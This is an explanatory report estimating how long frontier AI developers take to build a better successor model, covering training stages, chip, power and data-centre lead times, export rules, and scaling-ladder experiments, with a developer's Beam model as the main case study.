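# How long it takes to build a better frontier AI model: compute, data movement, experiments, reliability checks and independent validation

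## What counts as a successor and when the clock starts

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors build these models by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model can write, reason and operate other programs well. Each developer then starts on a better model, often before releasing the last one. The speed of this cycle matters to people who forecast AI progress, and to regulators and safety researchers because it determines how long they have to examine one model before the next replaces it.

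An estimate of how long it takes to build a successor needs to specify how much better the new model has to be, which event starts the clock and which event stops it. Without these definitions, estimates of four weeks and two and a half years may both be right for the same model.

### The stages of a build

Training a large model first requires thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), a building to house them and enough electricity to run them. Meanwhile, some of the staff gather and clean the text and code the model will learn from. Others look for improvements to the architecture, data mixture and training settings. They test each change on small models before using it on a large one, usually with a scaling ladder, a series of test models of increasing size that shows whether a gain persists as models grow.

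Then the team freezes the recipe and begins pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of data, and after every batch the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which has wide knowledge but follows requests poorly. Post-training makes it useful, typically through a short round of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Finally, the developer tests how capable the model is, whether it fails in odd ways and whether it could help someone do serious harm, and may ask outsiders to test it too before release.

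Leading developers publish little about how long each stage takes, but Reflection AI, a New York start-up founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, has published a good deal. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents Beam, a text model with 501.3 billion parameters. Beam is a mixture of experts, a design in which a routing component picks a few sub-networks for each token, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active at a time. Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Midtraining then took 69.0 hours for a round that concentrated on technical material and 24.8 hours for one that concentrated on very long documents. The main reinforcement learning run lasted about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs.

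Beam provides measured stage lengths at one scale, on one company's machines, but it cannot stand in for a leading closed model. It is a mid-sized model intended for everyday coding work, and Reflection's case for it is based on cost per task, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Beam scored 80.1 against 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The forecasting company FutureSearch places it tenth among open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on the Artificial Analysis index, sixteen points behind the open leader. Reflection also rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four categories it assessed, including biological weapons and cyber offence. A developer whose model did worse on those tests would have more to do before release.

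### When to start and stop the clock

How long Beam took to build depends on which events one picks as the start and end. The dates below come from FutureSearch and Turing Post, an AI newsletter, and the run lengths come from Reflection.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the company, early 2024 | Release of the weights, 16 October 2026 | over two and a half years |
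| Turn to large open models, October 2025 | Release of the weights | about a year |
| Compute agreement with SpaceX, 22 June 2026 | Release of the weights | 116 days |
| Compute agreement with SpaceX | First announcement, 5 October 2026 | 105 days |
| Start of pretraining | End of the main RL run, with no gaps between stages | about 54 days |
| Start of the main RL run | End of that run | about 28 days |

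Choosing the wrong start date can make a forecast inaccurate. In August 2026 FutureSearch put the median release date for Reflection's flagship, Beam, at 25 January 2027. One reason was that the company's rented capacity on SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus had come online only in June, and "nobody compresses a frontier pretraining run plus post-training into a quarter". Beam's weights came out on 16 October, at the early edge of FutureSearch's 80% interval. Its large runs took 54 days, which fits within a quarter. It is also unclear whether Beam trained on that campus. If it didn't, the June date was irrelevant to its development. Reflection had been running experiments on several clusters with different generations of hardware.

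Starting the clock at the main training run leaves out the time spent searching for a recipe. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Those experiments may not have taken a large share of the development time, because many can run in parallel, but developers still have to wait for the results before freezing the recipe.

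The end point is no clearer than the start. When Reflection announced Beam on 5 October, the model was still in final red-teaming (tests in which people try to make it misbehave), according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), published the next day. Training in the ordinary sense was over, but the public could not yet download the model. Reflection's technical report dates the announcement to 16 October, the day the weights came out. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that the company had already begun training Beam's successor by the time of the first announcement. When development overlaps like this, the interval between two releases can be much shorter than the time it took to build either model.

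### How much better is better

From here on, a successor is a model that beats its developer's previous best by a margin stated in advance. Stating it in advance matters because a new model nearly always wins on some test, and a developer that picks the test afterwards can call almost anything progress. Beam is not a successor by this definition because it was Reflection's first open-weight model and had no earlier release to beat.

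One yardstick for the margin is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would mislead. Epoch instead fits a curve to all the results at once:

$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

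Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Overlaps between test results put every model on the same scale, even two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch then rescales the results to convenient numbers. A gain of ten points is a fixed shift along the curve, not a ten per cent improvement. A developer could promise five ECI points over its previous best, and outsiders could check. The single number hides uneven performance across subjects, so someone who cares only about biology, for example, would want a narrower test.

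On any measure, a successor's gain has to be larger than the noise. Reflection warns that randomness in a model's sampling can move its benchmark score by one or two points between runs, so a one-point gain is not enough to call a model a new generation. The company's reported score for Beam on DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering test, fell from 44.4 in October to 43.3 in the later technical report, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, rose from 80.9 to 81.6.

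A small margin can also make the answer misleadingly short. Beam solved 35% of DeepSWE tasks at the first attempt when its four-week RL run was 79% complete, and 41% at the end, about six days later. With a margin of five points on that benchmark, someone could report that a successor takes less than a week. The gain is real, but Reflection had added harder software-engineering tasks to the training mix during those same days, so the benchmark measured the skill that those tasks trained. The improvement might have looked smaller across many benchmarks.

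### Three routes to a better model

The quickest route to a successor is more post-training on an existing base model. The developer skips pretraining but still needs new tasks, time for RL and another round of tests. Reflection saw no plateau in Beam's scores as it increased RL compute, which suggests that more RL could have improved the model further.

A developer can also train a new base model of similar size on machines it already has, using a better recipe or better data. It would have to repeat every large run, which would take about 54 days with Beam's stage lengths, not counting the experiments that justified the new recipe.

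The slowest route is to train a larger base model on new hardware. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and would have occupied about half of OpenAI's stock for three months in 2025. Software that worked at the old size may also fail at the new one. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more computing than any one cluster could supply, so his team had to spread the training over several clusters and change how the system managed its state.

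A successor can take less compute to train than the model before it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released that February, although earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the difference by a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before they answer, and extra post-training began to improve models at least as much as extra pretraining with the same compute. Epoch estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of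 post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining with the same $2 million of post-training.

According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 mainly because doing so would have taken too long. A larger model works through its practice tasks more slowly, so every experiment takes longer, and OpenAI lacked the experiments and high-quality tasks to scale the methods up that far. It also faced pressure from rivals, including Anthropic, whose models were ahead on coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Transformer points out that OpenAI could have waited another year for a scaled-up GPT-5, but it was short of chips and under pressure to release a model.

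These figures are Epoch's inferences and cover only the final run. The tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Epoch thinks the whole development of GPT-5 probably took more computing than that of GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear from Epoch's account whether GPT-5's base was new, so GPT-5 could belong to either of the two routes that avoid a larger base. Even so, the account is enough to show that the wait can't be reliably calculated from the common assumption that a better model needs a bigger run.

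### The critical path and Amdahl's law

The shortest possible schedule is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Stages outside that chain don't add to the total. In Beam's post-training, for example, Reflection trained two models from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), one for coding and other agent tasks and the other for safety and alignment. It then merged the two, which it could do only after the slower branch had finished.

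Suppose pretraining and midtraining take 26 days, the agent branch 28, the safety branch 15, the merger 3 and final tests 14. Only the first two durations resemble Beam's; the others are invented. The critical path runs through the agent branch and takes 26 + 28 + 3 + 14 = 71 days. Halving the safety branch saves no time. Cutting the agent branch from 28 days to 8 saves 13 days rather than 20, because the safety branch is then the longer one and the total is 58 days.

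Amdahl's law puts a ceiling on this kind of saving. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors, and it holds for any chain of work. Let $s$ be the share of the time that nobody can speed up, and let everything else go $k$ times faster. The whole then goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

which approaches $1/s$ as $k$ grows and never passes it. Take a critical path of 100 days, 20 of them a safety review that the developer refuses to shorten, so $s = 0.2$. If better chips and automated research make the other 80 days ten times shorter, they shrink to 8 and the total is 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. Even if those 80 days shrank to nothing, the review would remain and the gain would be fivefold. A tenfold faster researcher or chip therefore does not bring a tenfold faster successor unless the fixed share is zero.

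### What can be shortened

Deciding what belongs in $s$ is hard. Some waits are physical. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart take at least 10 milliseconds. Reflection's figure that 3,547 steps made up 0.75% of Beam's pretraining run implies roughly 473,000 steps in total. One such exchange per step would have taken about 79 minutes over the whole run. A real step needs many exchanges in sequence, mostly over much shorter distances, so this is not Beam's actual minimum. But it suggests that the delay no engineer can remove may be far shorter than the 21.9 days the run took.

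Most of those days are due to the limits of 2026 hardware and software. Faster chips, faster links between them or better code would shorten the run, up to a point, so an estimate for 2028 should not treat the present figure as fixed.

Other waits result from decisions. For 1.7 of the 21.9 days, Reflection used the pretraining cluster for something else. The four weeks of RL were also a choice, since scores were still climbing when the run ended. The developer or its regulator sets the length of a safety review and can change it for good or bad reasons. In the 100-day example, cutting the review from 20 days to 5 would raise the maximum speedup from 5 times to 20 times without any advance in technology.

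## Waiting for chips, power and data centres

A developer has to wait for hardware when its next model needs more computing than it can free up on machines already running. More reinforcement learning on an existing model may need no new machines, but a much larger base model may need a data centre that hasn't been built. The wait can then be many times longer than the 54 days of Beam's large runs.

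The wait depends mostly on the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no wait for a developer renting less than $30 million of computing, and about half a year for one buying up to $1 billion of GPUs. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Sites costing $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three years, partly because they may need a large power plant. An order of around $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore adds roughly a year to the wait, though Epoch accepts that the true figure could be much smaller.

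The bottom of that scale was out of date by 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang asked every specialist cloud provider they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had taken all the capacity (*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). Cloud companies that once rented by the month now want contracts of several years, often with up to 30% of the price in advance, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

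### From wafer to finished chip

An AI accelerator combines processor dies, cut from a silicon wafer, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processor dies and joins many of them to their memory in a packaging process called CoWoS.

Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reported in early 2026 that TSMC's customers must pay for their place about six months before manufacturing starts, and that fabrication and packaging then take another four to six months. A chip designer may therefore commit to an order a year before delivery. Rush orders cost much more, and TSMC doesn't guarantee them.

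A customer who gets a place in the queue waits a year. In 2026 the main AI accelerators are all moving to TSMC's N3 process, and Chiam and colleagues expected N3 supply to fall short of demand for two years. TSMC has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more machines. Until then, one customer can get more wafers only if another gives some up. Shifting 5% of the N3 wafers used for smartphone chips in 2026 to Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would yield about 100,000 more GPUs, if enough memory and packaging were also available.

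Packaging is quick once a chip has a slot, but slots are scarce. Epoch AI assumes in its supply-chain model that TSMC completes the wafer about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships and that packaging starts about eight weeks before shipping. These two periods overlap, so adding them would overstate the wait. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but six months later *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported that capacity was short.

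The tools for new packaging lines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). That delay affects TSMC's expansion and isn't an extra wait on top of a GPU order's delivery time. Each new generation of Nvidia chips also ties up test equipment for longer. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the earlier Hopper chips, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

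Memory may stay scarce for longer than processors. Samsung has already allocated its whole 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation, and expects the shortage to last into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Its rival SK Hynix expects a shortage until 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). It is unclear how much SK Hynix has left to sell. CNews reports that the company's production is effectively sold out until 2029, while Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports long-term contracts covering more than half of planned capacity in 2027 and 2028.

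Even in a severe shortage, when the year's chips are sold out, a developer that reserved its chips in 2025 may receive them on schedule, while a newcomer with the same money waits for the next free allocation. The developer's own delivery dates are therefore more useful for a forecast than the state of the market.

### Power and construction

Building the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States, but the average wait for power is four years, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). The four-year figure comes from the property company JLL. A developer that applied for a grid connection on the day construction began could have a finished building without power for two years.

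Developers avoid part of this wait by generating their own electricity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A site can also get power earlier by agreeing to cut its consumption sharply when demand peaks, perhaps 1% to 5% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate construction timelines for large American data centres. The sites it tracked were projected to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. No AI site had yet reached a gigawatt when Epoch published that range in November 2025.

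| Site | Time to build | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 1, about 300 megawatts | 122 days | Achieved |
| xAI's Colossus 2, to 1 gigawatt | 12 months | xAI's projection in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, to 1.2 gigawatts | About 2 years | Builder's plan |
| Meta's Hyperion, more than 1.5 gigawatts | 4 to 5 years | Estimate for the whole site |

xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, the fastest known build of its size, after others had told it to expect two years. It put the machines in a disused factory in Memphis, so it didn't have to build a shell, and the site needed less than a third of a gigawatt. The 122 days are therefore a good lower bound for filling an existing building with GPUs but a poor one for building a new gigawatt campus. Large sites also open in phases, so a developer may start training long before construction ends. Epoch expected Hyperion's first phase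 to open in January 2028, well before the site's completion.

After the roof is on, workers must still fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default, and longer if its images show no cooling or power equipment by then. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power and others when its computers come online, so a site may be declared operational before its cluster is ready for a large training run.

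Data centres often open later than announced. In early 2026 the analysts Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the AI data centres due in the United States that year would be late or never built, mainly because of shortages of electrical equipment and power, as TechSpot reported. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. The satellite-imaging company SynMax later found signs of delay at about 40% of sites, but the companies involved denied the delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

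### Calculating the wait

A developer can order chips, put up a building and arrange power at the same time, so only the longest of the three waits is on the critical path. Installation follows it:

$$\text{hardware wait} = \max(\text{chips},\ \text{building},\ \text{power}) + \text{installation}$$

Each term is the time remaining from today. Suppose a developer starting from nothing needs 12 months to get chips, 21 to construct the building, 48 to get a grid connection and 5 for installation. The wait is 48 + 5 = 53 months. If gas turbines can supply power by the time the building is finished, the wait falls to 21 + 5 = 26 months. In a vacant building that already has power, the wait is 12 + 5 = 17 months. Faster chip delivery would shorten the wait only in this last case. The formula slightly overstates the wait when workers can install the first racks before the last chips arrive.

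### Owning chips without having them free

Even a developer with a huge cluster may have to wait, because it needs the same chips to serve customers, run experiments and train its next model. Customer demand can grow faster than any data centre can. Use of OpenAI's models through its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

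Suppose serving customers took 30% of a developer's chips at the start of such a rise. Without more efficient software or new chips, it would take 75% by the end. A training run that needs half of the chips, the share Josh You estimated for a run of 10^27 FLOP at OpenAI in 2025, would have fitted in October but not in March.

The developer then has to decide which projects or customers get less computing. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free computing for coding and business products, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was shelving projects for lack of computing. Anthropic's customers had frequent outages. Its API worked 98.95% of the time over 90 days, compared with the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually achieve, which suggests Anthropic had little capacity to move from customers to research.

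At Google, the shortage led to quarrels between researchers. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards, according to Hindustan Times. Unnamed insiders also said that the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation for projects he favours, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little computing went to long-term research. Google's parent company expects to spend up to $200 billion on capital projects this year. The number of chips a company owns is therefore a poor guide to its next model unless one also knows how many the team building it will get, and for how long.

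Renting a rival's existing cluster can be much quicker than building one. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk at xAI in late March 2026 to negotiate, and in May Anthropic announced a lease of more than 300 megawatts from Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. After about two months of talks, Anthropic had access to capacity that would normally take a year or two to build. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an opinion piece, attributes the deal to xAI's inability to make use of Colossus 1. Such deals depend on someone having chips to spare. Meta considered supplying Anthropic as well but decided against it for the time being. The start-up Arcee had secured capacity from a partner, but the deal fell through when the partner's data centre was delayed.

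### Moonshot and Z.AI

A government can also take away computing that a developer already uses. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing in data centres abroad. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far below the 6,144 newer GPUs used to pretrain Beam.

A week later, Reuters described the expected effect on two Chinese developers. Moonshot AI rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or longer, because the computing available in China can't replace it. One person estimated that K4 could slip to mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3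 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so.

Chips are only one cause of the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder to distil their models, which means training another model on their answers. According to one of Reuters' sources, these safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed November. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source expected the new rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. That further delay was still a forecast. The rule had been in force for a week, and operators already supplying Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain licences. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* does not distinguish between the two delays when it cites Reuters for the claim that reduced access to chips had set Z.AI back.

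For Moonshot, the two effects are harder to separate. The doubling from six months to 12 depends on losing all overseas computing, but the safeguards had already slowed the company by an unspecified amount. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. It has publicly denied that distillation explains K3's performance.

All of the estimates come from unnamed people, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. Insiders could also have reasons to blame Washington for delays that had other causes. The six-month gap between major releases is public, but it leaves out smaller updates. By late November, Tom's Hardware was ranking a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro as China's best, so Moonshot had improved on K3 within about four months.

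For a Chinese developer, the legal limit can matter more than any delivery time. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, describes a surplus of computing capacity in Asian data centres since the rule tightened. Those chips are installed and have power, but Moonshot may not be allowed to use them. Domestic hardware only partly fills the gap. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

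### Can better algorithms replace missing chips?

Better algorithms can reduce the need for more chips, power and data centres. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. More recently, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models of 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Z.AI got much of what it wanted from the larger model without having to train it. But the claim is the company's own, and it doesn't show how much compute Z.AI saved, because a smaller model can still need a great deal of training.

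The argument is stronger for a successor than for a race between companies. A successor only has to outperform its developer's previous best model, and a good idea may make that possible on old hardware. In a race, a rival with more chips can often adopt the same idea and stay ahead.

Ideas take time as well. If the successor needs $r$ times the computing that the developer has, and better methods halve the requirement every $d$ months, the developer has to wait

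$$d \times \log_2 r$$

months for the methods to close the gap. With a fourfold shortage and an invented halving time of eight months, that is 16 months. It beats the 26 months for a new gas-powered site in the earlier example but is slower than installing chips that have already arrived. The halving time also depends on hardware, because researchers test new methods on the same scarce chips. Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing to mean fewer or smaller experiments and so fewer algorithmic improvements. Moonshot's own forecast points the same way, since the company would hardly expect its release interval to double if it thought better methods could make up for lost computing in time.

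### When the hardware wait is zero

Hardware lead time adds nothing to the estimate when a large enough cluster is already built, powered, tested and available for the successor model. The developer can then start training as soon as its recipe is ready, even if the wait for a new grid connection is four years and a year's supply of memory chips is sold out.

Large developers try to avoid long waits by ordering chips, power and data centres years ahead. Since August 2024 the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, although a gigawatt site takes at least a year to build. Capacity can double in less time than a site takes to build because work on the next site begins long before the last one opens. A developer with regular deliveries has to wait only for the next one, or can start with what it has, unless it chooses to hold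 out for better chips. A developer faces the full lead time if it needs more than it ordered or loses access to what it had.

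## Experiments before the main training run

Developers experiment on small models first, even when a cluster is available and pretraining could start the next day, because mistakes are expensive to discover during a large run. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 GPUs for about three weeks. A team that learned in the third week of such a run that its data mixture was poor would have lost most of that time.

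Many of these experiments can run at the same time. One group can test a new attention design while another tests a filter for web pages, as long as both compare their results with the same baseline. Researchers cannot design other experiments until they have earlier results, so the length of this stage depends more on how many rounds must run in sequence than on the total number of experiments.

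### Beam's scaling ladder

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection tested every proposed change to Beam's pretraining on a scaling ladder, including changes to the architecture, training settings, data mixture and number formats. The test models ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, compared with 23.4 billion in Beam. In each experiment, all the models had the same ratio of width to depth and were trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

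The team first trained the existing recipe at each size and measured its validation loss, which is the model's error when it predicts text that it did not see in training. It then fitted a curve through the results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP. Because $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, the loss falls as compute grows and approaches $c$, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

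Next, the team trained the same sizes with the proposed change. A lower loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Reflection converted it into compute. It calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss $L$ and divided that by the compute $C$ that the new recipe used:

$$\text{compute efficiency} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

A value of 1.10 means that the old recipe would have needed 10% more compute for the same result.

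As a made-up example, suppose that $a = 0.2$, $b = -0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, with compute measured in multiples of one test run. The old recipe reaches a loss of 0.700 in one test run, and the new one reaches 0.698. The compute efficiency is then $(0.198/0.2)^{-10}$, or about 1.11, so the old recipe would need about 11% more compute to lower its loss by the same 0.3%.

Such small differences are easy to confuse with chance, because two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. Reflection found that a change had to move compute efficiency by more than 5% before the team could treat the effect as real, which in the invented example is a difference of only 0.001 in the loss. Tests on models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave the team little useful information.

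A proposal passed if it reliably raised compute efficiency across model sizes without making training unstable or worsening the model's results on other tests. Some failed the last condition. For example, removing a set of adjustable parameters from the attention layers strictly limited the values inside those layers, which should help stability, but the model then performed worse on long texts, so Reflection kept the parameters.

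Small tests can also mislead if they use data differently from the final run. Beam's training run went through its code data about 2.3 times on average, because there was not enough good code to avoid repeating it. A test with 1% of the tokens would never run out of fresh code, so it would make a small, high-quality dataset look better than it would be in the full run, which would have to repeat it many times. Reflection therefore shrank the available data in proportion to the run. A test with 1% of the tokens gets 1% of the code, so it repeats that code as often as the full run did.

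Periodically, Reflection bundled many proposals and trained the next-largest model on the ladder with them. If the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. The combined test was necessary because two changes that help separately may interfere with each other. It also gave the midtraining and post-training teams an early look at the new recipe. But the parallel streams of work have to be combined at each bundle, so a slow experiment can delay the others or be left out.

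The method predicted Beam's validation loss well across four orders of magnitude in compute. That is good evidence for this recipe, but validation loss doesn't show how well the finished model will do a day's programming work.

### How long a round takes

Training compute grows roughly with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the model's size. If Reflection used the same ratio as in the final run, the 6-billion-parameter test took about 6.6% of Beam's pretraining compute, and a 0.5-billion-parameter test took about 0.05%.

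Excluding the time Reflection spent on other work, Beam's pretraining took 20.2 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 124,000 GPU-days. At those percentages, and with equally efficient use of the chips, the 6-billion test would take about eight days on 1,000 GPUs. The 0.5-billion test would take less than a day on 64 GPUs, and the full cluster could run 96 of them at once. Developers can therefore screen ideas quickly on the smallest useful models, but confirming them near the top of the ladder takes a week or more unless each test gets a larger share of the chips.

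Reflection's work on English web text included three successive decisions. The first was the choice of a classifier, a small program that grades web pages by quality. The team sorted the same pages with several classifiers and trained a ladder on each result. Reflection's own classifier gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DCLM, a widely used public one.

After choosing the classifier, Reflection divided the pages into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. Since the final run would be much longer than any of the tests, Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45% of the web tokens. It had to make this decision before testing how often to repeat the best pages, because the right number of repeats depends on how much text remains. The best repetition schedule was about 10% more compute-efficient than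 sampling all the remaining pages equally.

If each decision needed an eight-day test and two days of analysis, making the three decisions in sequence would take 30 days. A developer with spare chips could finish in 10 days by testing all the combinations at once, but would use about seven times as much compute. With four classifiers, five cut-offs and five repetition schedules, testing one decision at a time takes 14 ladder experiments, while testing every combination takes 100. This works only if the team can list the options in advance. If the results suggest an option the team hadn't listed, it has to run another round of tests.

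Tests that don't require training new language models can also save time. Reflection compared its classifiers with human and AI judgements of page quality and got the same ranking as in the training experiments. A team that trusts such a check can discard weak classifiers before training any language models. Larger models still need some testing because the best number of tiers changed with model size. The choice of nine tiers was an extrapolation that no experiment had shown to be best.

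### Research compute and the final run

Like OpenAI, some other developers spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
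|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are estimates. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, an assumed utilisation and an assumed rental price. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

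The rest of the money paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, as well as experiments like Reflection's. The shares don't measure time, since many experiments can run in parallel.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments. The leader has to try many plausible ideas to find the few that work at scale. Followers can read the leader's publications, hear rumours, study its models' behaviour or train on their answers. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. Followers should therefore be able to use more of their compute for final runs.

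Beam's recipe contains several such savings. Reflection took much of the model's mixture-of-experts design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the scheme for repeating good web pages from the open OLMo 3 project. It also took the rules for adjusting the learning rate to batch size and run length from earlier papers, which left fewer values to determine with its own tests.

MiniMax's higher share fits the explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.AI's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether the explanation is right.

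### When machine time sets the pace

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days. The experiment runs for six of them, and people spend the other four writing code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. If an AI system did all the human work instantly, the cycle would still take six days. It would be 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast, which is the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law when 60% of the time is fixed.

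But better thinking may also reduce the machine time. A good researcher might notice on the second day that a run is failing and stop it, or get the answer from a smaller model. If that cut the machine time to three days and the human work still took no time, the cycle would be 3.3 times faster. If better choices also halved the number of cycles, the whole stage would be 6.7 times faster. The limit of 1.67 times applies only if the AI system runs the same experiments that people would have run.

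### The dispute over compute

How far thinking can replace experiments affects whether AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion, in which they improve AI research, and so themselves, at an accelerating rate. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a shortage of compute would hold back even a huge number of AI systems doing research.

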